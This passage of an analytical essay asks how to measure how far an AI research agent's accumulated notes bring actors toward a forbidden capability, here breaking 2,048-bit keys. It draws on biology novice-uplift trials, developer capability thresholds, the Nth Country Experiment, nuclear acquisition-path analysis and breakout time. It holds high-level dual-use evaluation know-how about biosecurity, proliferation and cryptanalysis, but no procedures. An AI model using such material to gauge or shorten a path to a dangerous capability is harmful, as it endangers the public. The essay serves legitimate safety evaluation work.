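| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.1 |

Every row has an odds ratio of 4.7. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio and can be read as roughly "4.7 times as likely", but this reading is badly wrong when success is common. The risk ratio also cannot exceed 1/*p*₀, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If half of the control group succeeds, even perfect help can only double the rate.

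A small risk difference can still matter a lot if one success is enough to cross the threshold. Suppose ten teams try independently and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10%. With the help in the first row, that chance rises to about 37%.

### A trial with 153 beginners in a laboratory

Most early trials were small and found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 groups used either the web alone or the web plus a model, and a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Neither found significant uplift. Both tested plans and answers, and it was unclear whether models would help someone do laboratory work. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), put complete beginners in a laboratory with or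 without an AI system, but it was too small to settle the question.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 participants recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA.

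All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the scorers couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

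Hong and colleagues preregistered the primary endpoint as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9), the risk ratio is 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), and the odds ratio is 0.78. The estimates suggest that the models slightly lowered the success rate, but one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The risk ratio's interval is also consistent with the models having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

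### What the intermediate steps added

Only nine people succeeded, so the primary endpoint provides very little information about the other 144. Hong and colleagues had also defined a milestone for each task that participants could reach without finishing it. The table compares the milestones with full success on four of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models | Risk ratio for full success |
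|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus | 13.2% | 13.0% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The closest is for growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group fully succeeded (*P* = 0.059). The model group also finished that task about six days earlier on average, which is a significant difference. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success was significant too. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the group someone was in could have affected their attendance.

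Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had got that far. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

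The researchers also pooled the success rates from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this sort by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The pooled estimate uses far more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

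The trial had too few participants for the low success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were near 6%. At that baseline, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, meaning it would have missed a real doubling nearly two times out of three. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore inconclusive, and an operator who took it as proof that the models gave no help would be mistaken.

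### A much larger effect at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* the same month, with a very different result. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks that people can solve at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and did programming tasks, usually one each.

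In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them. This is a large effect, with accuracy about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them. Experts without models, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 0.222. The same ten people supplied all the written answers, so it is less certain how well these scores generalise to other novices.

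Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. But novices with models beat the best model, 0.278 to 0.211, on the biology part of Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest general exam in the study.

Models did not help participants on one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem. Participants scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, which Zhang and colleagues treat as about the same. Both groups had received the published paper describing the method the task depends on. The researchers suspect that participants therefore only had to read one paper instead of searching for the right literature. This evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants'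 instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But if the researchers' explanation is right, one well-chosen document made the models almost unnecessary, and an agent's notes could be such a document.

### Why the two studies disagree

The kind of work explains the difference better than the age of the models does, since participants in both studies used models from about the same generation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants had to produce an answer or a piece of code, so a novice could hand in what the model wrote. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants had to keep cells alive in a laboratory, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

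The endpoints also differ, since the computer study gave novices credit for each question, while the laboratory study's primary endpoint required the same person to succeed at three tasks. Fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA correctly, and models helped little with this step because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones about as often as people without models. Help with growing cells doesn't raise the completion rate much if most people get stuck on the DNA.

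The protocol-writing study by the UK AI Security Institute fits this pattern, because a feasible protocol is a document. The institute checked selected AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory, which shows that such instructions can work, but not that the people who wrote protocols with a model's help could have carried them out.

Factoring is entirely digital, apart from renting the machines. The programmers need no manual skill, and they can run the agent's code without understanding all of it. The small effect in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the agent's notes would help them little.

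### Why people can make a knowledge stock look less useful

If a novice with a model scores 0.253 and the model alone scores 0.492, the novice is getting about half the performance the model can achieve. A trial with such novices correctly measures how much the model helps them, but it would understate what the model could do by itself or with a skilled user.

Novices don't know which questions to ask and can't always recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick-looking cells may be the easiest way to ask what is wrong with them. Using the models more doesn't seem to have helped, since heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reports that in its internal laboratory studies people who interacted more with the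 model succeeded more often. Neither result shows whether heavier use affects success, because more determined participants may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench.

The gap could be wider still with an agent's notes. If the useful lemma is on page 6,000 and a team never opens that page, the trial will record no uplift. The agent, however, can search all its notes in minutes and may remember what it meant by them. A trial with people therefore puts a lower bound on what can be done with the stock, much as a test without good elicitation puts a lower bound on a model's ability.

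A fixed endpoint can also hide progress. Suppose the notes cut the remaining work on a fast factoring method from ten years to one. In a thirty-day trial, every team would fail with or without them, and the measured uplift would be zero. Two findings that are useless separately but decisive together would also each show zero uplift when tested alone, so adding up the uplift from each finding is a poor way to keep a budget.

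### Ladders and gates

An uplift trial measures how much the knowledge helps one actor with one task. Judging how close that actor is to a harmful outcome also requires knowing what else the actor lacks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in August 2026 by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how difficult the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad the outcome would be.

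Distance is measured by the resources and expertise an actor still lacks after getting help from AI. Everyone starts with some of what they need. A state may have laboratories, money and trained staff, while a beginner may have only an internet connection. Musheno gives the example of uranium enrichment, which a model may explain to anyone but for which it supplies neither centrifuges nor fissile material. The explanation helps a state that already has an industrial programme far more than it helps a person with a laptop.

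In more recent biology work that Musheno describes, researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them and obtained 16 that worked. He counts this as a new level of capability, but one that required expert researchers, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so a beginner couldn't make much use of it.

Musheno recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome and the actor, describe what the actor already has, and identify the bottleneck that the model removes. He also recommends that they measure the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill, list the human and physical obstacles that remain, and ask whether the same ability helps defenders. He wants US agencies to run tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states with and without a model.

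This is a useful description of what to measure, but it doesn't provide a unit. The rungs in CSIS's charts are illustrative, and one missing rung may stand for a week of programming while another stands for a billion-dollar factory. An actor also can't always make up for one rung with another, since a better explanation of enrichment doesn't replace a centrifuge.

### From uplift to a developer's threshold

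AI developers use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, each specify who the model helps and what that help could lead to. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns stronger actors, such as teams with moderate resources and expert support, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

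On the ladder, a model crosses CB-1 if it adds enough rungs for someone who has few, and CB-2 if it adds the last rungs to a higher gate for someone who has many. The same model can therefore be above one threshold and below the other. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a strong actor with some of the work without helping enough to reach the outcome that CB-2 covers.

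The word "significantly" is hard to apply because neither definition gives a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's 2025 trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, results of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protection. But because scores can't exceed the maximum, a ratio of 2.53 is only possible if the control group scored below about 40%. Had the control group scored 50%, even a model that gave perfect help would have reached only 2.0. If a developer set its threshold as a ratio, a better model could therefore look less dangerous simply because the control group had improved.

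An operator of a research agent could write a threshold in the same form, such as requiring the agent to stop if its notes would add more than one percentage point to the chance that a small team of programmers breaks a 2,048-bit key within thirty days. This threshold specifies the actor, the resources and the amount of help that counts, but measuring that help would be harder than writing the threshold.

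### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, long before there were language models, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to measure how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear weapon. It hired young physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing secret about weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Three took part over the course of the project, which was called the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be the next to build a weapon.

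The physicists had a library and access to computing. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff told them what result it would have produced. By 1967 the physicists had a design that Livermore's experts considered credible.

The experiment specified an actor, a knowledge stock and a criterion for success, and found that a few capable physicists with the open literature needed about three years to meet that criterion. It had no control group, so it measured distance and not uplift. To measure uplift, Livermore would have needed to give a second team something extra, such as secret notes, and see how much sooner that team finished.

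The experiment has limits as a measurement. It tested only one team, and another might have taken two years or ten. The staff who answered the physicists' questions knew how to design a bomb, so their answers may have been better than anything a real country could have learned from its own early experiments. The team also only had to produce a design on paper, so the experiment didn't test whether they could get the materials or build the factories.

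Time to success is still an attractive endpoint for testing an agent's notes, because it would detect a drop in remaining work from ten years to one, which a thirty-day trial would miss. But an operator would have to wait years for the teams to finish, and by then the agent's research would have advanced beyond the notes they were given.

### A trial of an agent's notes

To measure how much the factoring agent's notes help, the operator can randomly assign many similar teams to work with or without them, then compare the results. Testing the same team both ways wouldn't work, because on its second attempt it would remember what it learned on the first.

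Both groups need the same model, rented cluster and internet access, and only one group should get the notes. If the control group had no model, the trial would measure the combined effect of the model and the notes, and a strong model could make worthless notes look valuable.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind. The threshold framework compares human studies from 2023 to 2026, which concern the help people get from models. None of the studies it describes tests the knowledge an agent has accumulated over months of research. Zhang and colleagues came closest, by accident, when they gave both groups the key virology paper. But they had no group without the paper, so nobody can calculate how much the paper itself helped.

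The amount of labour required may be one reason. Suppose 5% of teams succeed at a task without the notes and 10% succeed with them. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the operator would need about 340 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If each team had three programmers working for a month, the study would take about 170 person-years. Finer endpoints, such as the steps that Hong and colleagues counted, would reduce the number of teams needed, but only if somebody knows which steps lead to the target.

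Running copies of the agent would cost much less than hiring people. An operator could start hundreds of copies with the notes and hundreds without, and none would remember an earlier attempt. This would give the exact comparison that trials with human teams can't, but only for knowledge stored in files, because both groups would still have whatever is in the model's weights. The result would apply to the agent as the actor, and the operator would still have to estimate how much of the gain a team of programmers could get from the same files.

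Because the stock grows every day, a three-month trial would tell the operator how useful it was three months ago.

### When a successful trial is the disaster

Suppose the trial goes ahead and one of the teams with notes factors a newly generated 2,048-bit key in three weeks. The operator now knows that the distance was short, but three more people have the forbidden capability. The more clearly the trial demonstrates success, the more it does what the rule was meant to prevent. The Nth Country Experiment had this problem on a small scale. The physicists started from public sources, but the design they produced was secret, and the government released the summary report only decades later, with large parts blacked out.

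Researchers usually test a harmless proxy, a task that requires similar skills but doesn't end in the forbidden result. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants practised skills that matter for misuse by growing harmless cells and making a harmless virus. The five tasks used unrelated materials, so their products didn't combine into anything dangerous.

A proxy is safer than the real task but less realistic. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project, all of which made the proxy easier. Beginners who fail at it would therefore probably also fail at the real task with the same models and the same amount of time, but those who succeed might still be stopped by something the proxy left out.

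A proxy also has to require whatever the actor is missing. In biology, the procedures are known, so researchers can find a harmless one that shares most of its steps with a dangerous one. For factoring, a smaller key wouldn't work as a proxy, because the published sieves can break it without the notes. The operator could instead ask teams to re-prove a recent theorem in number theory that the notes don't mention. That would measure how much the notes help with number theory in general, but it could easily miss the one lemma in them that matters for factoring. The operator couldn't choose a proxy that needs this lemma without already knowing what it is.

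## Counting the remaining steps when the route is known: nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a version of the operator's problem. They want to know how close a state is to having material for a weapon, and they can't find out by letting it try. They have the advantage of knowing the steps, because several states have already made such material. Inspectors can list the steps, cross off those a state has completed and estimate what remains.

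### A goal as a graph of steps

If there is more than one way to reach the goal, a plain list doesn't work, so analysts draw a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is something an actor can have, such as a material, a theorem or a working program. Each arrow is a step from one point to another, weighted by how hard the step is. Arrows into the same point are alternatives, so an actor needs only one of them.

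Let *D*(*v*) be the smallest total weight of the steps an actor still has to take to reach point *v*. It is zero for everything the actor already has. For any other point,

*D*(*v*) = min [*w*(*e*) + *D*(*u*)],

where the minimum runs over every step *e* that leads to *v*, *u* is the point where that step starts, and *w*(*e*) is its weight. At the target, *D* is the length of the cheapest remaining route, which makes it a candidate for the distance *d*(*K*, *F*).

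The formula assumes that each step starts from a single point, but some steps have several joint requirements. Suppose a theorem needs lemmas X and Y, and both depend on an identity that would take two weeks to prove. After that, X takes one more week and Y takes three, so X is three weeks away and Y is five. Adding these distances gives eight weeks, but the labour is only six because the identity needs to be proved only once. Two people who divide the lemmas between them after the identity is proved would finish in five weeks. Adding the distances of joint requirements therefore overstates the labour whenever they share a step, and overstates the time whenever people can work in parallel.

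Whether steps use up what the actor has also matters. *SPEAR* (2025), a study of computer network security, uses a graph in which attackers can take a step only if they have all of that step's starting points. If no step removes anything the attacker has, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a route exists. If steps can remove things, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Knowledge is the easier case, because proving a new lemma doesn't use up an old one. Finding the route that takes the least work can still be hard because of shared steps like the identity.

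### How safeguards analysts grade a path

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. As part of its planning, it uses acquisition path analysis to look for every plausible way a particular state could get weapons-usable material. Renda, Kim and colleagues explain in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* that a path counts as technically plausible if the state could acquire one "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, within five years.

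*Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2015) turned this analysis into a calculation. In its graph, the points are forms of material and the arrows are processes. A state can divert material it has declared, misuse a declared plant, build a hidden one or import material secretly. If the state has no plant of a given type, the analysts delete the arrows for misusing one. They keep the arrows for hidden plants, because any state might build them.

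Experts then grade each step for technical difficulty, time and cost. A grade of 0 means that the step is very attractive to the state, and 3 that it is very unattractive. The mean of the three grades is the step's weight, and the sum of the weights is the length of the path:

*w*(*e*) = (difficulty + time + cost)/3

*l*ᵢ = sum of *w*(*e*) over all steps *e* on path *i*.

A program lists every path and sorts them by length. For an invented state with a large civilian nuclear industry, it found 2,060 paths. Listner and colleagues tabulated 21 of these, with lengths from 2.33 to 12.0. The shortest has one step and the longest has eight.

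The model is simple because it stops at weapons-usable material. A weapon also requires a working device, so a model of the whole project would have to end by requiring both the material and the device, which a single chain of steps could not represent.

The grades describe how hard a step would be without inspectors. The chance of getting caught enters the calculation separately. Listner, Canty and colleagues call estimating that chance for hidden plants an unsolved task in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*.

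### One finding, two paths

In this example, two paths with unlabelled steps lead to the same target. Path A has three steps and path B has two. A finding then cuts the weight of B's second step from 3 to 0.33. All the weights are multiples of one third, so the rounded figures can be off by 0.01.

| | Before the finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 + 2 + 1.67 = 4.67 | 1 + 2 + 1.67 = 4.67 |
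| Path B | 2.33 + 3 = 5.33 | 2.33 + 0.33 = 2.67 |
| Distance (the shorter path) | 4.67 | 2.67 |

B is now the shortest path. An analyst who had studied only A, because it had been the shortest, would have missed the change. This is a good reason to list all the paths, as Listner and colleagues do.

The finding removed 2.67 from a step but only 2.00 from the distance, because B had been 0.67 longer than A. Had the finding cut the step from 3 to 2.33, the two paths would have tied and the distance wouldn't have changed. A run of findings on the second-shortest path can therefore leave the distance unchanged until that path becomes the shortest. The amount counted against a budget for a finding thus depends on which findings came before it.

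Listner and colleagues don't use the lengths as distances. They divide the length of the shortest path by the length of each path to get the state's payoff for succeeding on it, *d*ᵢ = *l*₁/*l*ᵢ. If inspectors detect an attempt with probability *p*, and detection costs the state *b*, its expected gain from trying path *i* is

(1 − *p*)*d*ᵢ − *pb*.

This is zero or less once *p* reaches *d*ᵢ/(*d*ᵢ + *b*). The researchers set *b* at 1/9, so the required detection probability for the shortest path is 90%, in line with what the IAEA has considered sufficient for sensitive plants. In their invented state, the requirement is 82% for a path of length 4.67 and 64% for the path of length 12.0.

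A fivefold increase in length thus lowers the inspection target by only 26 percentage points. This is reassuring if the lengths are rough, but it also makes the targets insensitive to real change. In the example with A and B, the finding halved the length of path B, but the target for B rose only from 89% to 90%, while the target for A fell from 90% to 84%. Because the shortest path always has a payoff of 1, the payoffs also don't show that the state as a whole has come much closer. They are useful for dividing inspectors among the paths of one state, but an operator who wants a margin for a research agent would need the length itself, on a scale that stays the same from month to month.

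### Averaging grades

The lengths may not work as such a scale, because the grades they depend on are only an ordering. A 2 is worse than a 1, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between 2 and 3. If the time grades stood for weeks, months, years and decades, the gaps would be very unequal.

This can change which path is shorter. The grades behind path A could be (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and those behind path B (3, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). If the four grades have the values 0, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their order and the experts' opinions stay the same. But A's length is now 7.67 and B's is 7.33, so B is the shorter path even before the finding.

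Averaging also lets a good grade make up for a bad one. An idea that nobody has had yet might get 3 for difficulty but 0 for cost and 1 for time, because writing it up would take an afternoon. Its weight would be 1.33, the same as that of a fairly easy, fairly quick purchase with a cost grade of 2. A state with enough money can make that purchase, but it may not be able to buy the idea.

No step can weigh more than 3, even if it is impossible. Ten trivial steps weighing 0.33 each therefore total 3.3, which is more than a single impossible step.

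Someone could instead rate a path by its hardest step. Path A would get 2 and path B would get 3. The finding would lower B only to 2.33, so A would still have the lower score and the distance wouldn't change. This rule suits a case where one missing skill stops everything, while a sum suits a case where the actor can do every step and only needs time and money. Vincze and Nemeth (2014), in *Effect of State-specific Factors on Acquisition Path Ranking*, set out to test different attributes and ways of combining them on hypothetical states, which suggests that specialists didn't consider the choice settled.

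### Estimating how long a path takes

Replacing the grades with estimates of time would remove some of these problems, because a month is the same length at every step. The IAEA needs such estimates anyway to apply its five-year limit. Renda and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call estimating these times the hardest part of the analysis, because a task that is easy and fast for one state may be difficult and slow for another.

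Published assessments disagree about how hard enrichment is. Renda and colleagues quote some studies which claim that every enrichment method requires sophisticated technology in large and expensive facilities. Others describe enrichment as feasible for a country with little technical skill and little industry. An analyst who relied on the first group of studies would exclude a path that an analyst who relied on the second would include.

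The estimates are better when the state would use its existing plants, because their capacity is mostly fixed and known to the analysts. For a hidden plant, the state can vary the money, staff and equipment, and each choice changes the time needed. Renda and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Work that would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime took less than half as long, because the managers did the steps faster and in parallel. The operator of a research agent should expect a similar speed-up, since many copies of the agent can work on separate steps at once.

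Engineering estimates of this kind also leave out a state's decisions. A study of nuclear latency, the time a state would need to get a first weapon, found that such estimates tended to be wrong for known cases because motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than the engineering. Renda and colleagues exclude paths that are more than five years away, but they cite research on American intelligence that found analysts can underestimate a foreign programme's progress by about that much. A path they exclude may therefore already exist.

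The same group was no more optimistic in later work. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) concluded that assessments of capability and completion time may be less objective than people had suggested. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence, and found that completion-time assessments "can be fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias". They also described replacing human judgement with algorithms as contentious.

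The IAEA has since built software for the analysis. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes how it lets the teams responsible for different states analyse paths and set detection targets in a standard way. This should make the results more consistent, but they will still be inaccurate if the teams share a wrong estimate of how long a step takes.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is a narrower measure and, with inspectors in place, a more dependable one. It is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, starting from what it has now. In its simplest form,

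*T* = *W*/*r*,

where *W* is the enrichment work still to do and *r* is the rate at which the state's plants can do it. If 12 units of work remain and the plants can do 6 units a month, the breakout time is two months. At 1 unit a month, it is a year.

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers used breakout time as a measure. The US government estimated this time at two to three months before the agreement and wanted at least a year, long enough to notice an attempt and respond. The agreement kept *W* large by limiting the stockpile and how far Iran could enrich it (3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It also kept *r* small by limiting the number of centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. Inspectors could check all of these limits by counting and measuring.

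In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) also entered the agreement's terms into a model like the one Listner's group had built, and judged the model useful for analysing a real case.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. That estimate covered only the material, which is one of the joint requirements for a bomb. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Ynetnews report on American intelligence, gives an estimate from before June 2025 of three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb.

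In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. American intelligence then lengthened its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon to between nine months and a year. By May 2026, after two months of a new war, the estimate had not changed. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, and Iran still had its highly enriched uranium. Israel National News' *US report* called this estimate Iran's "breakout time", although it includes building the weapon. Comparing it with Blinken's one or two weeks, which doesn't, would greatly exaggerate what the strikes had achieved.

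Nobody outside Iran can easily check the newer estimates. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they still couldn't verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and didn't know where 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material was. Ynetnews reports that the highly enriched uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. More than a year earlier, the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is.

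The rate is uncertain too. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has still not let the agency inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the plant isn't working and Iran has no other, *r* is zero and the formula gives no breakout time. If it is working, the time could be short. The formula is as good as it was in 2015, but inspectors no longer have current values to put into it, so an estimate that stays the same for a year is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

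### Why material is easier to count than knowledge

While inspectors had access, breakout time worked because uranium has properties that knowledge lacks. Any kilogram at a given enrichment is as good as another, so amounts can be added. A second copy of a lemma adds nothing, and two different lemmas that are useless separately may be very valuable together.

Stealing nuclear material also reduces the amount left behind. An inspector can compare what came into a plant with what went out and what is still there, and a difference is a reason to investigate. A thief can copy the factoring agent's notes without removing anything, so even a perfect inventory of the notes would not show that a second actor had moved much closer to the forbidden capability.

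Uranium used in one weapon isn't available for another, so it makes sense to say that a stockpile is enough for ten weapons. A fast factoring method isn't used up when it breaks a key, so it would still work on the millionth.

For the same reason, the distance can grow again where it depends on material. Iran could export or dilute its stockpile, and a state that loses its plants needs time to rebuild them. Deleting the agent's notes lengthens the distance only if no copies exist and the model didn't learn their contents in later training. Similarly, the engineers who built Iran's plants keep what they learned even if the plants are destroyed.

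Production also has a speed limit. A plant that does 6 units of work a month can't do 12 overnight, so inspectors who visit every week can bound how much has changed since their last visit. Knowledge has no comparable limit, because a single finding can remove most of the remaining work.

Computing time is the part of the factoring problem that resembles nuclear material, because it can be counted and the small team uses it up. Factoring a 2,048-bit key by the best published method takes about 10³⁵ operations, so on a machine that does a billion billion operations a second, the "breakout time" is around three billion years. A tenfold improvement in the code would cut it to about 300 million years, which is still no threat. The operator could track this figure as confidently as inspectors once tracked Iran's centrifuges. But the figure assumes the published method, and a new method could need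 far fewer operations, which would shorten the breakout time on the day the agent wrote it down.

### Dividing one step into two

A count of steps also depends on how the analyst divides an activity into steps. The shortest path in the invented state of Listner and colleagues is a single step with a weight of 2.33. If an analyst split that step into preparation and execution, and the experts gave each part the grades they had given the whole, the path would have a length of 4.67. It would fall from first place to somewhere between 22nd and 38th, even though the state's situation had not changed.

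Merging steps makes a path shorter. Because a step can't weigh more than 3, an analyst could bring the path of length 12.0 down to 3 or less by calling all eight steps one project.

Experts might notice the split and give the two halves lower grades, but with only four grades, they often couldn't make the halves add up to the whole. Hours don't have this problem, because a 40-hour step can be split into 15 hours and 25 hours without changing the total. The same is true of money and computer operations. An operator who wants a total that doesn't depend on how the steps are described should therefore count one of these quantities, although analysts estimate the hours for unfamiliar work badly.

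Safeguards analysts reduce this problem by agreeing on the steps beforehand. Listner and colleagues start their analysis of every state from the IAEA's Physical Model, a common description of the materials and processes involved, so the path lengths of different states are comparable. Agreeing on a description doesn't establish that it is correct, and a philosopher's argument about the weather makes it doubtful that logic alone could settle which description is.

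### Miller's weather

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wanted to be able to say that one false theory is closer to the truth than another. An obvious way to measure closeness is to count each theory's errors. In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller showed that the result can depend on the vocabulary used to state the theories.

Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. The wet forecast, "not hot, rainy, windy", has one error and the dry forecast, "not hot, not rainy, not windy", has three, so the wet forecast seems closer to the truth.

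We can also describe the weather with two new words. Weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither hot nor rainy, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither hot nor windy. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary can express everything the old one can.

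| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wet forecast | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dry forecast | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If we count errors in terms of hot, rainy and windy, the wet forecast has one and the dry forecast has three. If we instead count in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, the wet forecast has three and the dry forecast has one, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same.

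The same could happen with a test of the factoring agent. If an examiner asked three yes-or-no questions about the mathematics behind a fast method, an agent that answered two correctly would look closer to the method than an agent that answered none correctly. Another examiner could ask three different questions that together cover the same facts and get the opposite ranking.

A common reply is that some descriptions are more natural than others. Heat and rain are separate conditions, and we can detect heat with a thermometer and rain with a bucket. To find out whether the weather is Minnesotan, we have to check both and compare the results. "Minnesotan" looks like an artificial combination, and on this view we shouldn't count errors in such terms.

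A defender of Miller can answer that the definitions also work in reverse. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either both hot and Minnesotan or neither", and complain that this was the artificial combination. Logic alone can't settle which words are artificial, so the objection to Miller needs support from causes, instruments or laws of nature. That support is strong for the weather. It is also strong for safeguards, where the points on the graph are physical materials and many of the steps happen in plants that an inspector could visit. It is weaker in number theory, where a mathematician can divide the same proof into three lemmas or ten, and often decides how only after finding the proof.

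Asking how much work remains, instead of how many facts are wrong, avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose the dry forecaster is certain that rain and wind come exactly when it is hot. One look at a thermometer would then correct all three of her errors. If she held the three beliefs separately, she would need three observations. An examiner judging how close the agent is to the capability would have to find out which of its mistakes a single discovery would correct together. A list of right and wrong answers doesn't show this.

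## Counting the remaining steps when nobody has made the thing: mirror bacteria

When nobody has made the forbidden thing, as with mirror bacteria, people can still name some of the steps to it. But unlike nuclear analysts, they have no finished example to check the list against, and they don't know how long the last part takes. Since December 2024, scientists and officials have argued in public about how far away mirror bacteria are and where research should stop.

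### What mirror bacteria would be

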